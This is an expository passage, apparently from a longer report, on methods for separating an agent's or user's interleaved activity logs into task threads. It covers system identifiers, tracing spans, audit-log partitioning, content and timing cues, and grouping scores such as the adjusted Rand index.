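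Tasks can also affect each other when they change the same thing. In an example from Long and colleagues, two programming jobs for the same website both need changes to one file, so their tool recommends doing them one after the other. Fourteen of the 16 developers in the study had experienced overlapping or conflicting edits. If one job breaks the other, a summary that describes each job separately may report both as successful and leave the user to discover the conflict.

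People who diagnose agents' failures need to group actions both by when they happened and by how they relate. For *DiLLS* (2026), researchers interviewed eight experts who develop multi-agent systems. The experts wanted to examine related actions together even when they were far apart in the log, partly because a later action can make up for an earlier failure. The researchers' tool divides an agent's progress into unbroken runs, but lets users filter the log to bring together non-adjacent actions. In a test, 12 developers found an average of 3.7 failures in 20 minutes with the tool, compared with 2.3 when they had only the log in time order. They were also more likely to find the same failures as one another. The tool also added summaries and status markers, so it is unclear how much the filter contributed.

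For most users, the best starting point is probably a separate account of each task, with times on the important actions and a way to switch to a tagged list or lanes. Each account should also mention any point where one task affects another. In the example, the account of the train task could end with "paid the fare at 3:10, two minutes after confirming the new meeting date with Sam".

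## Separating threads with identifiers recorded by the system

To draw lanes or write one account per task, a summarizer has to identify which thread each action belongs to. Software attaches numbers to many actions for other purposes, such as returning a result to the program that requested it. It makes sense to start with these numbers because a summarizer can group entries that share one without interpreting the entries.

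### Sorting the twelve actions

Assume again that the rail site and the expense form are open in two tabs of one browser, the chat with Sam is in a separate program, and the backup has no window.

An operating system gives each running program, or process, a number. If the browser has a single number, sorting by process gives three groups: the nine browser actions, the chat reply and the two backup entries. This puts the start and finish of the backup together, although four other actions came between them. But the train and the expenses stay mixed because both were handled in the browser.

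Different tasks often use the same program. When Jiang and colleagues built test logs by mixing recordings of different tasks, 96.7% of the 5,040 pairs of tasks within a log had an application in common. The figure was still 70.4% after excluding browsers and operating-system utilities. A process number is more useful for excluding programs that serve no task than for separating tasks. In the same tests, 2.5% of the labels they checked were wrong because their system mistook the screen recorder's own operations for separate tasks. The recorder's process number would have identified those entries.

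The operating system also records each process's parent, which is the process that started it. If the agent's software started both the browser and the chat program, they have the same parent, while the backup has a different one. This separates the agent's activity from other activity, which would help a user who wants to know what uploaded a confidential file, but it doesn't separate the agent's own tasks from one another.

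The parent process can also be misleading. *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) describes a user who clicks a link in an email program while a browser is already open. The email program starts a second browser process, which only passes the link to the first. The page therefore opens in a process that the email program did not start.

Window and tab identifiers separate the example's threads best. The rail tab has actions 1, 2, 5, 7 and 10, the expense tab has 3, 4, 9 and 12, the chat window has 8, and the backup entries have no window. These groups match the four threads exactly, but only because the agent happened to give each task its own tab. If it had used one tab for both sites, all nine browser actions would be in one group. For the employee in Rome, the identifiers would instead split one task into several groups, because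 a single travel request involves an email, a spreadsheet and a web form.

Each tool call has its own identifier, so grouping by that identifier puts each of the agent's ten actions in a separate group. It can still connect entries that belong to one call, such as the start and end of a build that runs while the agent works on something else. A session identifier covers a whole conversation with an agent, so it would put all ten actions in one group unless the user had started a separate session for each job.

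| Identifier | Groups in the example | Actions outside their group's main thread |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 1–5, 7, 9, 10, 12; 8; 6, 11 | 4 |
| Parent process | 1–5, 7–10, 12; 6, 11 | 5 |
| Window or tab | 1, 2, 5, 7, 10; 3, 4, 9, 12; 8; 6, 11 | 0 |
| Tool call | Ten single actions (backup not covered) | 0 |
| Agent session | 1–5, 7–10, 12 (backup not covered) | 5 |

The zero for tool calls is not much of an achievement, since groups of one can't mix anything.

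### A number that travels with the request

Each of these numbers belongs to one program or one session, but a task often passes through several programs. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) explains that a single web search at Google could involve thousands of machines, many of which served other requests at the same time. An engineer who wanted to know why one search was slow had to separate its entries from those of other requests.

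A tracing system can separate the records of different requests in two ways. It can use statistics to infer which records belong together from the times of messages between machines, which works with any program but needs a lot of data to be accurate. It can also tag every record with an identifier for the original request, which requires modifying the programs. Dapper, Google's tracing system, uses tags.

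Dapper gives each request a trace identifier, a 64-bit number almost certain to be unique. Each operation performed for the request is called a span. A span has its own identifier and records the identifier of its parent, the operation that caused it. The first span has no parent. When one program calls another, it passes the trace and span identifiers with the call. When a program postpones work, Dapper stores the identifiers with that work and restores them when the work runs, so it remains linked to the request.

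Here is how such a record might look if a user asked for the train and the expense claim in one message, and the agent gave each job to a subagent:

| Span | Parent | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Handle the user's message |
| 2 | 1 | Run the train subagent |
| 3 | 1 | Run the expense subagent |
| 4 | 2 | Search trains to Lyon |
| 5 | 3 | Attach hotel receipt |
| 6 | 2 | Select a train |

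All six spans have the same trace identifier, so grouping by trace would merge the two jobs. The jobs can be separated by their parent spans, since spans 4 and 6 lead back to span 2 and span 5 leads back to span 3. This works regardless of the order of the entries. But if one agent did both jobs itself, spans 2 and 3 would not exist and every action would have span 1 as its parent, so the tree would provide no more information than the session identifier does.

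Dapper sometimes failed to follow a request or linked unrelated events, but only 40 C++ and 33 Java applications, out of thousands, needed their developers to pass on some identifiers by hand. Nearly all of Google's programs used the same few libraries to communicate and schedule work, so the core changes took fewer than 1,000 lines of C++ and 800 of Java. Tracing is harder on a personal computer, because the browser, chat program and backup program may come from three companies and share no library.

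Dapper was also built for studying performance, and two of its design choices would work badly for a summary. It recorded only a sample of requests, and Sigelman and colleagues found that one request in thousands was enough for many purposes. A sampled record of an agent's afternoon could easily omit the payment. For privacy, Dapper stored the names of operations but not the data they carried, so a reader could see that the agent had selected a train but not which one.

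### What agents record in 2026

Many AI products now record their work as the same kind of tree. The common format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardizes how software records its own operation. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* (2026) shows a typical record, with one span for the agent's run and a child span for each model call and each tool use.

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* list of fields includes identifiers for the agent, the conversation and the tool call, but no field for the goal of a particular run. The closest is the workflow name, though its examples are general, such as "customer_support_pipeline". The two colleagues' travel requests in the hard case from the office in Rome would presumably get the same workflow name.

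The format is also unfinished. In April 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* had the status "Development" and required a conversation identifier only where one was available. In June, the project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post on the blog of the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the conventions were still in development on August 21 and had no official release. Some of the field names that a summarizer would rely on are therefore likely to change.

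Support also varies between products. In May, OpenTelemetry listed full traces for the Copilot assistant in VS Code and beta traces for Claude Code, but only events and metrics for Codex. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, uses Claude Code as an example of a tool whose records may need converting to fit the standard.

Claude Code's records are fairly detailed. Last9's *Claude Code*, a guide from a monitoring company, lists one top-level span per user prompt, and identifiers for the agent and its parent on a subagent's model calls. Anthropic explains that a subagent's spans appear under the tool call that launched it, so one trace contains the whole chain of delegation. A summarizer can use these records to group activity by session, prompt or subagent.

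None of these identifiers reliably matches a task. A user who types "Book the train and file the hotel claim" puts two tasks in one prompt, and a user who follows up a booking request with "Take the later train instead" spreads one task over two prompts. Solace calls each message in a chat a "task" within a session, so its task identifiers have the same problem. It also records what started each one, such as a chat message or an automatic notification from another system, which helps separate work a person requested from work a program triggered.

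Software can also give several agents the same identifier. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, a proposal for the AI tools in the website-building system Drupal, describes a tag that is identical for calls by a parent agent and by its subagents. Other fields distinguish these calls, but every program that displays the records has to rebuild the grouping from them. The document proposes using OpenTelemetry's standard fields instead.

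A well-grouped trace can still be hard to label. OpenTelemetry's guide notes that, by default, products leave out prompts and tool inputs because these may be sensitive. The trace might then show a summarizer that three calls belonged together and that each used a browser tool, but not that they concerned a train. An organization can turn on content recording, but it then has to protect a much more revealing log.

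### Pairing results with calls by guesswork

Jiang and colleagues converted coding-agent runs into 9,459 pairs of a tool call and its result without even a tool-call identifier to match them. Their rule treats the earliest calls in a burst as the ones without output, because commands that write something often return nothing. The rule fails when such a command comes last, as in the earlier example of a read, a test and a write.

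For a burst of N calls with M results, the number of possible pairings grows quickly. If the results arrive in the same order as the calls but any call may lack one, there are C(N, M) pairings. If they can also arrive out of order, there are N!/(N−M)!:

| Calls | Results | Pairings if order is kept | Pairings in any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 60 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 120 |

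Matching results to calls in order can fail even when their numbers are equal, as in the last row. When calls run in parallel, a quick file read may finish before a slow test that started earlier, so their results could be swapped unless the software restores the original sequence. With identifiers, only one pairing is possible in every row.

A wrong pairing barely affects the grouping if the whole burst served one task. But if an agent searches for trains and opens the expense form in the same burst, a swap would attach the form's text to the train search. Any method that groups actions by content could then put the search under expenses. Since Claude's tool format includes identifiers, at least some of these links probably existed when the agents ran, and keeping them in the log would have taken almost no effort.

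The conversion also dropped the users' messages and any agent commentary that came without a tool call. This could be the greater loss for a summarizer. It can learn the purpose of the next few actions from a remark like "Now for the hotel claim", but not from any identifier in the log.

### Programs that seem to connect everything

Security investigators have studied a related problem in audit logs, where an operating system records which files and network connections each process uses. An investigator who finds a malicious file can follow these records backward to see where it came from. But anything a process reads could affect anything it writes later, so an investigator who has only process numbers must link each output to all of that process's earlier inputs.

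Suppose a browser handles n requests one after another, each with one input and then one output. The first output has one possible source, the second has two, and so on, which makes 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n+1)/2 possible links. Only n of them are real, so 100 requests give 5,050 possible links and 100 real ones. Lee and colleagues call this dependence explosion.

It would also affect the running example. The browser reads the hotel receipt at action 4 and sends the passenger's name to the rail site at action 7. An audit log would therefore contain a path from the receipt to the rail site, and a summarizer that relied on the log could report that the agent had sent the receipt there.

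Lee and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a staged attack. Over 29 minutes, a user visited 11 websites and received 14 emails. The user clicked a malicious link in one of the emails, and the browser downloaded a program that gave an attacker access to the computer. An administrator later noticed the program running and tried to trace its origin. The ordinary audit log showed that the program came from the browser, but the browser had 225 network connections, and any of them could have been the source.

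Guessing by time would have wrongly picked a connection to Google, the closest one to when the browser saved the file. Between the visit to the malicious page and the save, 21 harmless connections were active. This is partly because the browser queues its file writes and carries them out later.

Lee and colleagues' remedy, a system called BEEP, divides a long-running process into smaller units. Long-running programs spend most of their time in a loop, where they wait for an event, handle it, and wait again. BEEP treats each pass through the loop as a unit, so an output is linked only to what the program read during that pass. All 94 long-running Linux programs that Lee and colleagues examined had such loops. BEEP finds them without the source code by monitoring trial runs for outer loops that read input or produce output. In the Firefox browser, nine of 25,564 loops met these criteria.

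Cutting a process into units can split a single task, because one unit may pass work to another. For example, a web server can have one loop that receives requests and puts them in a queue, and a second loop that takes them out and answers them. BEEP records these handovers so that it can rejoin the two halves of a request. But it has to ignore other kinds of sharing. Every request may update the server's activity record, for instance, and following that connection would link all the requests again.

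For the staged attack, the resulting graphs of who read and wrote what were as follows:

| Method | Processes | Files | Communication channels | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audit log | 51 | 15 | 251 | 354 |
| New segment at each network read | 50 | 14 | 39 | 145 |
| BEEP | 10 | 2 | 6 | 23 |

The middle row shows an earlier method. Its graph has fewer than half the links of the ordinary one, but it lost the path back to the malicious email, so size alone is a poor measure of a graph. BEEP kept that path. Across three staged attacks, its graphs were on average 40.93 times smaller than those from the ordinary log, while it slowed programs by less than 1.4% and added about 12% to the size of the log. Three attacks are not many, and the researchers designed them, but the reduction is large enough to be convincing evidence that a process number is far too coarse for this job.

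Units can also be too large or too small for a summary. In the email program that Lee and colleagues tested, the outer loop covered a whole visit to the mailbox, so BEEP had to use a second loop inside it to separate individual messages. When someone books a train, each click or page load may be its own unit, and the division into units doesn't show that 40 of them made up one booking.

Later work tried to divide programs in ways that mean more to people. Ma's (2017) slides present MPI, which divides programs according to the data structures that represent a user's tasks. In one example, MPI divides Firefox by website and a file-sharing program by input file. MPI requires the program's source code and some annotation by developers. *autoMPI* (Alhanahnah, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes an automated version. Dividing the browser by website would correctly separate the train from the expenses,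 but it would merge two expense claims filed on the same site.

### Same identifiers, different purposes

These numbers have a more basic limit because they record how an action came about, while a task is defined by what the action was for. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* similarly criticizes OpenTelemetry's agent fields for identifying the software that ran but not who authorized it or under what constraints.

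Suppose one user asks for a trip to Lyon, and the agent has one subagent compare trains and another compare hotels. A second user asks for a train and an expense claim, and the agent again uses two subagents. Both traces have one message at the top and two branches below it, although the first request is arguably one task and the second is clearly two. Grouping by message wrongly merges the second user's tasks, and grouping by subagent separates them but splits the first user's trip.

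Identifiers therefore work better as constraints on a grouping than as the grouping itself. Two entries with the same tool-call identifier should almost always stay together. Entries from a backup program should not be grouped with the train booking, regardless of what was recorded around them. A shared tab or session is only weak evidence that entries belong together, and a summarizer should override it when the content of the actions or the movement of data between them suggests a different grouping.

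Developers could also have the agent record its purpose as it works, for example by opening a new span called "train booking" whenever it turns to that job. Both Dapper and OpenTelemetry allow custom fields, so this needs no new standard. Recording the purpose would have separated the train booking from the expenses even with one agent, one session and one tab. A login that serves both jobs is still hard to place, because a span in Dapper's tree has only one parent. The developer could put the login directly under the user's message, above both jobs, or record both task names in a custom field.

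Such a label would still be the agent's own account of what it was doing, so an agent that misunderstands a request will also mislabel its actions. Labels also don't help with existing logs or with human activity, since people don't record when they switch tasks.

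## Separating threads by content, timing and data flow

When identifiers don't separate the tasks, a summarizer has to rely on other cues, such as whether two actions happen close together, concern the same file or mention the same name, or whether the agent takes something from one page and uses it on another. Simple rules can detect most of these cues, but judging what an action was for usually takes a language model.

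One way to compare the cues is to count the pairs of actions that each one links. The twelve-action log has 66 pairs, and in 17 of them both actions belong to the same thread (ten pairs in the train booking, six in the expense claim and one in the backup). An ideal cue would link those 17 pairs and none of the other 49. Suppose the agent takes one action a minute, and the log records what each page displayed and what the agent typed:

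| Cue | Rule for linking two actions | Correct links | Wrong links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time gap | No pause of over five minutes between them | All 17 | 49 |
| Application | Same program | All 17 | 20 |
| Screen | No change of page between them | 3 (1–2, 3–4, 5–7) | 3 (5–6, 6–7, 10–11) |
| Artifact | Same booking, claim, chat or backup | All 17 | 0 |
| Words | A noun in common | 4 (2–5, 3–12, 4–9, 6–11) | 0 |
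| Data passed | Content from one reappears in the other | 3 (2–5, 4–9, 5–10) | 0 |
| Return | The agent comes back to a page it had left | 4 (2–5, 4–9, 7–10, 9–12) | 0 |
| Purpose | Same goal | All 17 | 0 |

The perfect scores for artifacts and purposes are less impressive than they look because they assume that the hard part, working out which booking an action concerns or what the action was for, has already been done.

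### Time gaps

A program can separate actions by time gaps, starting a new group whenever the pause between two actions exceeds a limit called a time-out. In the example, any time-out longer than a minute puts all 12 actions in one group, and any shorter time-out puts each action in its own group.

The best evidence on time-outs comes from web searches. In 2008, Rosie Jones and Kristina Klinkner of Yahoo published a study in which human editors sorted queries by the task they served. As Dumais reports in *Task-Based Search* (2013), the data covered 8,266 queries from 312 user sessions over three days. The editors identified 2,922 goals, which are single needs such as finding a park's website, and grouped them into 1,820 missions, such as planning a hike. Of the tasks, 17% were interleaved and 20% belonged to a hierarchy of larger and smaller tasks. According to *Finding task boundaries in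 search logs* (2008), a blog post about the study, no time-out identified the boundaries between tasks with more than 70% precision.

A labelled session in a patent by Klinkner and Jones (2011), *Segmentation of Search Topics in Query Logs*, helps to explain why. Someone makes ten searches about hiking near San Francisco, and their goal changes six times. The pauses at those changes range from three seconds to 20 minutes, while the pauses between neighbouring searches for the same goal range from about two and a half minutes to eight. A five-minute time-out would cut the session at two of the six changes and once in the middle of a goal, and would miss the other four changes. The person also returns twice to a general search for hikes after looking up particular places, and even a time-out that made every cut correctly couldn't rejoin those searches.

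Lucchese and colleagues chose their 26-minute time-out because about 84% of the pauses in their log were shorter. A 15-minute time-out scored no better than the five-minute one. Their sample came from the 1,000 users with the most queries in a 2006 AOL log, and these heavy users may interleave tasks more than most people. But the Yahoo study, which used a random sample, also found that time-outs work poorly.

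Long pauses can also occur within a task. Dumais describes someone who spent several hours over three days searching for how to fix a washing machine. In an agent's log, a pause may just mean that the agent was waiting for a slow build.

Time gaps are therefore of little use for detecting interleaving or detours. Start and end times are more helpful for detecting concurrent work and background processes. If the backup starts at 3:06 and finishes at 3:11, it was running when the agent paid the fare at 3:10, regardless of the order of the entries.

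### Applications, windows and screens

The application's name is easy to record, and a change of application can reveal a detour such as the reply to Sam. The name can also identify a background program that runs under its own name. But it can't separate the train from the expenses, because both are in the browser.

This is a common problem. The earlier figure from Jiang and colleagues, that 96.7% of the task pairs in their mixed test logs had an application in common, is high partly because the tasks were similar, with 88.9% of the pairs coming from the same professional field. The figure also compares whole tasks, so two tasks count as sharing a browser even if one used it only briefly. Two individual actions in the same application are probably somewhat better evidence of a shared task than the figure implies.

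A good grouping method can handle this overlap. Jiang and colleagues scored their system with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well two groupings agree, with 1 meaning they are identical and 0 meaning they agree no more than chance would predict. The system scored 0.973 on logs where some of the tasks came from the same field and 0.984 on logs where none did. Only 14 of the 126 logs were of the second kind, but the small difference suggests that the system relied mainly on cues other than field.

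Window changes can also be misleading when only one task is under way. The method of Leno and colleagues failed after 426 seconds on a log of 509 actions from the employee who habitually glanced at other worksheets. The glances added connections to the method's graph that had nothing to do with the order of the work. In a log of 693 actions from a colleague who did the same job, the method found five variants of the routine in 42 seconds. Leno and colleagues knew why the employee was switching, but the switches alone don't distinguish a glance from a change of task.

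By the mid-2000s, researchers were looking for better cues than application names. TaskTracer, a research system from 2005, had users declare their current task. A component added in 2006 predicted the task from the window in use, so that the system could ask the user to confirm a switch. Its designers wanted very few false alarms because each one would interrupt the user's work.

In *SWISH*, Oliver, Surendran and Thakkar (2006) tried to detect tasks automatically by working out which windows were related. *Window Grouping*, a patent application from the same year by Oliver, Surendran and colleagues, explains that a program can do this by comparing the words in window titles, the history of switches between windows, or both.

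Switching history is useful when one task needs several windows. The office employee in Rome alternates between a spreadsheet and a web form while copying a traveller's details, and a program that links windows the user often switches between would correctly join them. In the train and expenses log, however, four of the six screen changes are between the rail site and the expense form, so the same rule would join the two tasks that most need separating.

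Current systems still use window titles, but a language model reads them together with other evidence. For each event, Jiang and colleagues have a model record the application, the visible title of the page or file, and the item the person was working on. The same model later groups the activities, with instructions not to assume that different applications mean different tasks. A title such as "Expense claim, March" can therefore be evidence of a task, but a change of title doesn't always start a new one.

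### The artifact worked on

An artifact is a thing that actions work on, such as a file, a web page or a database record. To use this cue, a program extracts an identifier for the artifact, such as a file path or a claim number, and links actions with the same identifier. The order of the actions doesn't matter, so the cue can reveal interleaving and concurrent work as well as detours. It can link action 3, opening the expense form, to action 12, submitting it, despite the eight actions between them.

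Linking actions by artifact works best when each task has its own artifact. Jiang and colleagues found that 2.4% of the task labels they checked in their test logs were wrong because tasks shared a workspace, for example when two data-analysis tasks involved edits to the same notebook. Comparing smaller units would help, so a summarizer could link spreadsheet actions by the sheet, the row or the person named in the row, rather than linking every action in the spreadsheet. Jiang and colleagues similarly suggest paying more attention to identifiers within the artifact and to what is on the screen.

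Conversely, one task may involve several artifacts, or one artifact with several names. Jiang and colleagues describe a website that appears both as a code repository called study-frontend and as the web address review-trial.web.app. Their system keeps a list of such aliases for each task, so it can add a later action under either name to the same task.

Some programs also handle almost every artifact. If the backup's log entries listed every file it uploaded, the hotel receipt would be among them, and a simple rule would link the backup to the expense claim. A summarizer should therefore give less weight to an artifact that a program handles along with thousands of others.

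### Recurring words and names

Two actions that mention the same project, person or place often belong to the same task. In the table of twelve actions, "hotel" links the receipt attachment with the amount entry, and "train" links the search with the selection. Matching nouns misses most of the booking, because "Enter passenger name" and "Pay fare" share no noun with the other train actions. Matching verbs too would wrongly link the rail site with the expense form through "Open", and the passenger's name with the hotel amount through "Enter".

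Lucchese and colleagues measured the similarity of wording in two ways. They compared the three-letter sequences in each query, and they counted the single-letter changes needed to turn one query into the other. Each comparison gives a distance from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common), and they averaged the two. For "train" and "trains", the words share three of their four different sequences, which gives a distance of 0.25. One added letter, divided by the six letters of the longer word, gives 0.17. The average is 0.21, compared with 0.9 for "train" and "fare".

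Related queries may share no words, as with "kobe bryant" and "nba", so Lucchese and colleagues also measured distance in meaning by comparing how strongly each query was associated with articles in Wikipedia and Wiktionary. If the wording was close enough, they used only the distance in wording. Otherwise, they used the smaller of that distance and four times the distance in meaning. This would bring "train" and "fare" closer only if their distance in meaning were below 0.225.

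The encyclopedia made little difference to the overall scores. With one grouping method, the F-measure was 0.71 for wording alone, 0.68 for meaning alone and 0.72 for the conditional rule. The encyclopedia may have helped with pairs like "kobe bryant" and "nba", but most related searches probably had similar wording anyway. A current language model can link many such pairs without an encyclopedia.

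Klinkner and Jones's patent gives a more detailed picture of what words can do. It reports how accurately individual cues answered four questions about pairs of queries, after the removal of repeated queries:

| Question | Baseline | Best wording cue listed | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the goal change between neighbouring queries? | 63.1% | 85.0% | 59% |
| Does the mission change between neighbouring queries? | 59.9% | 79.3% | 48% |
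| Do any two queries share a goal? | 94.8% | 95.3% | 10% |
| Do any two queries share a mission? | 70.5% | 78.9% | 28% |

The baseline for shared goals is high, presumably because two queries from the same user rarely serve one goal, so a program that always answers no can be right about 95% of the time. Using the queries' wording removed a much larger share of the errors about changes between neighbouring queries than of the errors about which queries belong together. A summarizer that has to reconnect the train booking must make the second kind of judgment, which is harder.

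Jones and Klinkner did better by combining the wording of queries with the similarity of their search results and how often people followed one query with the other. Their classifiers were up to 92% accurate at finding changes of goal, and between 89% and 97% accurate at deciding whether two queries belonged to the same task. The blog post gives the example of people who search for "tribeca salon" after "new york hairdresser". A summarizer could similarly learn that entering a passenger's name often follows selecting a train. This would help link actions 5 and 7, but it wouldn't identify which booking an action belonged to if the agent had two in progress.

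Names can also create false links. In the labelled session, the searcher switches from hiking to car repairs and searches for "auto body shop; San francisco". The query shares two words with "hiking; San francisco" but belongs to a different mission. Matching words would also miss "Fort funston", which is part of the hiking mission but shares no words with the earlier hiking queries. In a company log, the company's own name would also create false links because it appears in nearly every task.

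### Data passed from one action to another

A stronger sign that two actions belong together is that one uses something the other produced. If an employee copies a traveller's name from a spreadsheet and pastes it into a form, a program can match the copied text to the pasted text. It can also match the path of a downloaded file to that of a file attached later. These links are especially useful for interleaved requests of the same kind. If an employee has two travel requests in progress, the name in a copied cell shows which request the copying belongs to.

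Data flow can also distinguish frequent switching within one task from frequent switching between tasks. The employee in Rome carries data from the spreadsheet to the form every few seconds, so the two windows probably serve one task. The agent in the running example switches between the rail site and the expense form without carrying any data between them.

Some methods discard this information. Leno and colleagues remove the data that changes from case to case, including copied text, which makes sense for finding actions that a robot could repeat. But the names in that data are the most useful part of the log for separating two colleagues' requests.

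In the example, matching values link the search results to the selected train, the train's price to the payment, and the hotel receipt to the amount on the form. A program can follow these links, so the search also connects to the payment through the selected train. The program has to compare the values themselves because an agent can read a value on one page and type it into another much later, with no copy or paste in the log. But if the receipt is in dollars and the agent converts the amount to euros, the numbers no longer match.

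Data can also pass between separate tasks. Suppose the agent downloads the receipt for the Lyon train and attaches it to a later expense claim. The link is real, and a user may want to know about it, but booking the train and claiming its cost are arguably different tasks. Very common values can also produce misleading matches. The user's name might appear in both the booking and the claim, and a quantity of "1" could match almost anything.

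None of the studies discussed here tests copied values or attached files on their own, so it is unclear how many threads these cues would separate. They seem most useful as strong evidence for a few links, particularly when the copied value is long or unusual.

### Returning to an earlier state

People and agents often leave a task half-finished and come back to it. A program can detect this by comparing the current page, file or screenshot with earlier ones. In the example, the agent selects a train from the search results it left at action 2, and later pays from the booking page it left at action 7. It also returns to the expense form at actions 9 and 12.

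This cue works well for interleaving and detours because both involve a return. It also complements the unchanged-screen cue, and together they connect all five train actions and all four expense actions. Unchanged screens link actions 1–2, 3–4 and 5–7, and returns link 2–5, 7–10, 4–9 and 9–12. The only wrong links involve the backup, which a summarizer can exclude by its process number.

Returning to a page is less informative when many tasks start from that page. The employee in Rome goes back to the inbox for every request, so linking all visits to the inbox would join a whole day's work into one thread. A return also doesn't show whether the detour before it was part of the same task. When the university employee comes back from another worksheet, a summarizer can tell only that the original work has resumed.

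### Stated and inferred purpose

The purpose of an action is the most direct cue, since a thread is defined by the task it serves. Sometimes the purpose is written in the log. For example, a user might ask for two jobs in one request, or the agent might write "Now for the hotel claim" before it opens the form. Otherwise, a language model has to infer the purpose from the other cues.

Jiang and colleagues do this by asking the model which long-running objective each activity is advancing. They warn the model that neighbouring activities may serve different objectives and that distant ones may serve the same objective. Setup and debugging belong with the work they make possible. This approach can in principle handle all four situations, and the objective is the only cue that could show whether someone looked up a laptop's price for a report or for themselves.

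A model can also mistake part of a task for a separate one. This accounted for 6.8% of the labels in Jiang and colleagues' check. For example, the system treated cleaning data as separate from analysing it. In about a third of those cases, though, the person had switched to something personal that the test's answer key left out, so treating it as a separate task was arguably correct.

Two of the instructions could affect the reply to Sam. One assigns a message to the task it is about, so if Sam wrote about the meeting in Lyon, the model might put the reply under the train booking. This adds five wrong links by the original answer key, but it might help a user who needs to know that the agent learned of a new date before paying. The other instruction is riskier because it lets the system merge tiny one-off tasks into a nearby larger one when it reviews its task list at the end. The system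 could then wrongly merge a ten-second reply about something unrelated into the booking.

### Three cues for an agent's memory

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Agent Memory in Contextual Intent*, tested a combination of inferred cues for a related purpose, helping an agent find the right information in its own history. Their system, STITCH, gives each entry in the history three kinds of label:

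- The current goal, such as "Day 2 Itinerary". A language model compares each entry with recent ones and keeps the same label until the goal seems to change.
- The type of action, such as comparing or booking. The model draws up an initial list from the first 50 entries, adds new types when none fits and periodically merges near-synonyms.
- The types of information involved, such as a price or a rating.

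For each question, the model chooses the labels that a useful entry should have. STITCH ranks entries by how many of those labels they match, and breaks ties by how close each entry is in meaning to the question. In the train and expenses log, paying the fare and entering the hotel amount would share a label for type of information, because both involve a sum of money, but they would have different labels for goal.

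Yang and colleagues tested STITCH on artificial histories of travel planning and debates, in which goals alternate and similar facts recur. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of the right answers that a system gives with the share of its answers that are right. The medium and long histories were six and 17 times as long as the short ones.

| History | Best other system | STITCH | Without goals | Without action types | Without information types |
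|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.804 | 0.844 | 0.463 | 0.753 | 0.735 |
| Medium | 0.566 | 0.682 | 0.257 | 0.527 | 0.511 |
| Long | 0.236 | 0.592 | 0.213 | 0.273 | 0.458 |

Removing the goal hurt performance most at every length. This supports using purpose as the main cue, although the other two clearly helped, especially in long histories. STITCH's advantage may be specific to work with several goals. On LoCoMo, a test of memory for conversations, it scored 0.703, while the model GPT-5-mini scored 0.811 when it read the whole conversation.

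These tests measure whether a system can answer questions, so they don't directly show how well it separates threads. STITCH could put an entry under the wrong goal and still find it through its other labels. It also creates a new goal label whenever it detects a change, so it can reconnect a resumed task only if the model reuses the earlier label or selects both labels when it looks for an answer.

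In a smaller experiment that addresses wrong merges more directly, Yang and colleagues changed how much history the model considered when it assigned goals, using one history of each length. With 100 entries instead of the usual 50, the model tended to merge distinct episodes. Performance dropped most on questions about facts that differ only in context, such as the price of a hotel on the first day of a trip and on the second.

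## Methods that group actions by task, and how well they work

Cues such as shared files or repeated names connect some pairs of actions, but a summarizer has to turn those connections into groups. Published methods do this in two main ways. A link-then-cluster method links pairs of items that seem to belong together, then treats everything connected by links as one group. An assign-to-task method goes through the log in order, compares each item with the tasks found so far, and either adds it to one of them or starts a new task.

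### A score for groupings

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares a summary's groups with an answer key by counting pairs of actions. Let N be the number of pairs in the log, p the number that the answer key puts together, q the number that the summary puts together, and J the number that both put together. Then

ARI = (J − E) / (M − E), with E = pq/N and M = (p + q)/2.

E is the average J over random shuffles of the actions among groups of the same sizes, so a random grouping scores about 0. J equals M only when the two groupings are identical, which gives a score of 1.

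The twelve-action log has 66 pairs of actions, and the answer key groups 17 of them together. The faulty three-step summary (1–4, 5–10 and 11–12) groups 6 + 15 + 1 = 22 pairs together. Only five of these are correct (1–2, 3–4, 5–7, 5–10 and 7–10), and the other 17 join actions from different threads. E is 17 × 22/66, or 5.67, and M is (17 + 22)/2, or 19.5. The score is (5 − 5.67)/(19.5 − 5.67), or about −0.05, which is slightly worse than chance.

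| Grouping | Pairs wrongly joined | Correct pairs missed | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps: 1–4, 5–10, 11–12 | 17 | 12 | −0.05 |
| Ten steps, with a cut at every switch | 0 | 15 | 0.17 |
| One group per program | 20 | 0 | 0.43 |
| One group per thread | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ten-step summary contains no wrong merges, but its ARI is only 0.17 because it splits each task across several steps. Grouping by program scores much higher, even though it merges the whole train booking with the whole expense claim. A summary can therefore have a high ARI and still contain wrong merges, so it makes sense to report the number of wrongly joined pairs as well.

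Scores that compare only boundary positions can't show that a task resumed, because doing tasks A, B and then A again produces boundaries in the same places as doing A, B and C.

### Linking messages in a chat

Researchers have studied link-then-cluster methods most thoroughly in chat disentanglement, the task of separating simultaneous conversations in one chat channel. Messages correspond to actions, and conversations to threads.

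The standard test data come from *A Large-Scale Corpus for Conversation Disentanglement* (Kummerfeld, Athreya and colleagues, 2018). It contains 77,563 messages, nearly all from a support channel for the Ubuntu operating system. Human annotators linked each message to the message or messages it answered, or to itself if it started a new conversation. Messages linked directly or through other messages belong to the same conversation.

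An early model by Micha Elsner and Eugene Charniak (2008) produces such links automatically. It scores each message against the earlier ones, using features such as shared words, the time between messages and whether one user mentions another. It links the message to the earlier one with the highest score, or to none if every score is below zero. Kummerfeld and colleagues used similar features in a small neural network.

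*Multimodal Conversation Structure Understanding* (2025) explains that links and the conversations built from them need separate scores. In the results below, overlap is the largest share of messages that can agree when each predicted conversation is paired with a true one. The last column is an F-measure that gives credit only for conversations with exactly the right messages.

| Method | Links (F-measure) | Overlap | Exact conversations (F-measure) |
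|---|---|---|---|
| Link each message to the one before | 0.350 | 0.276 | 0 |
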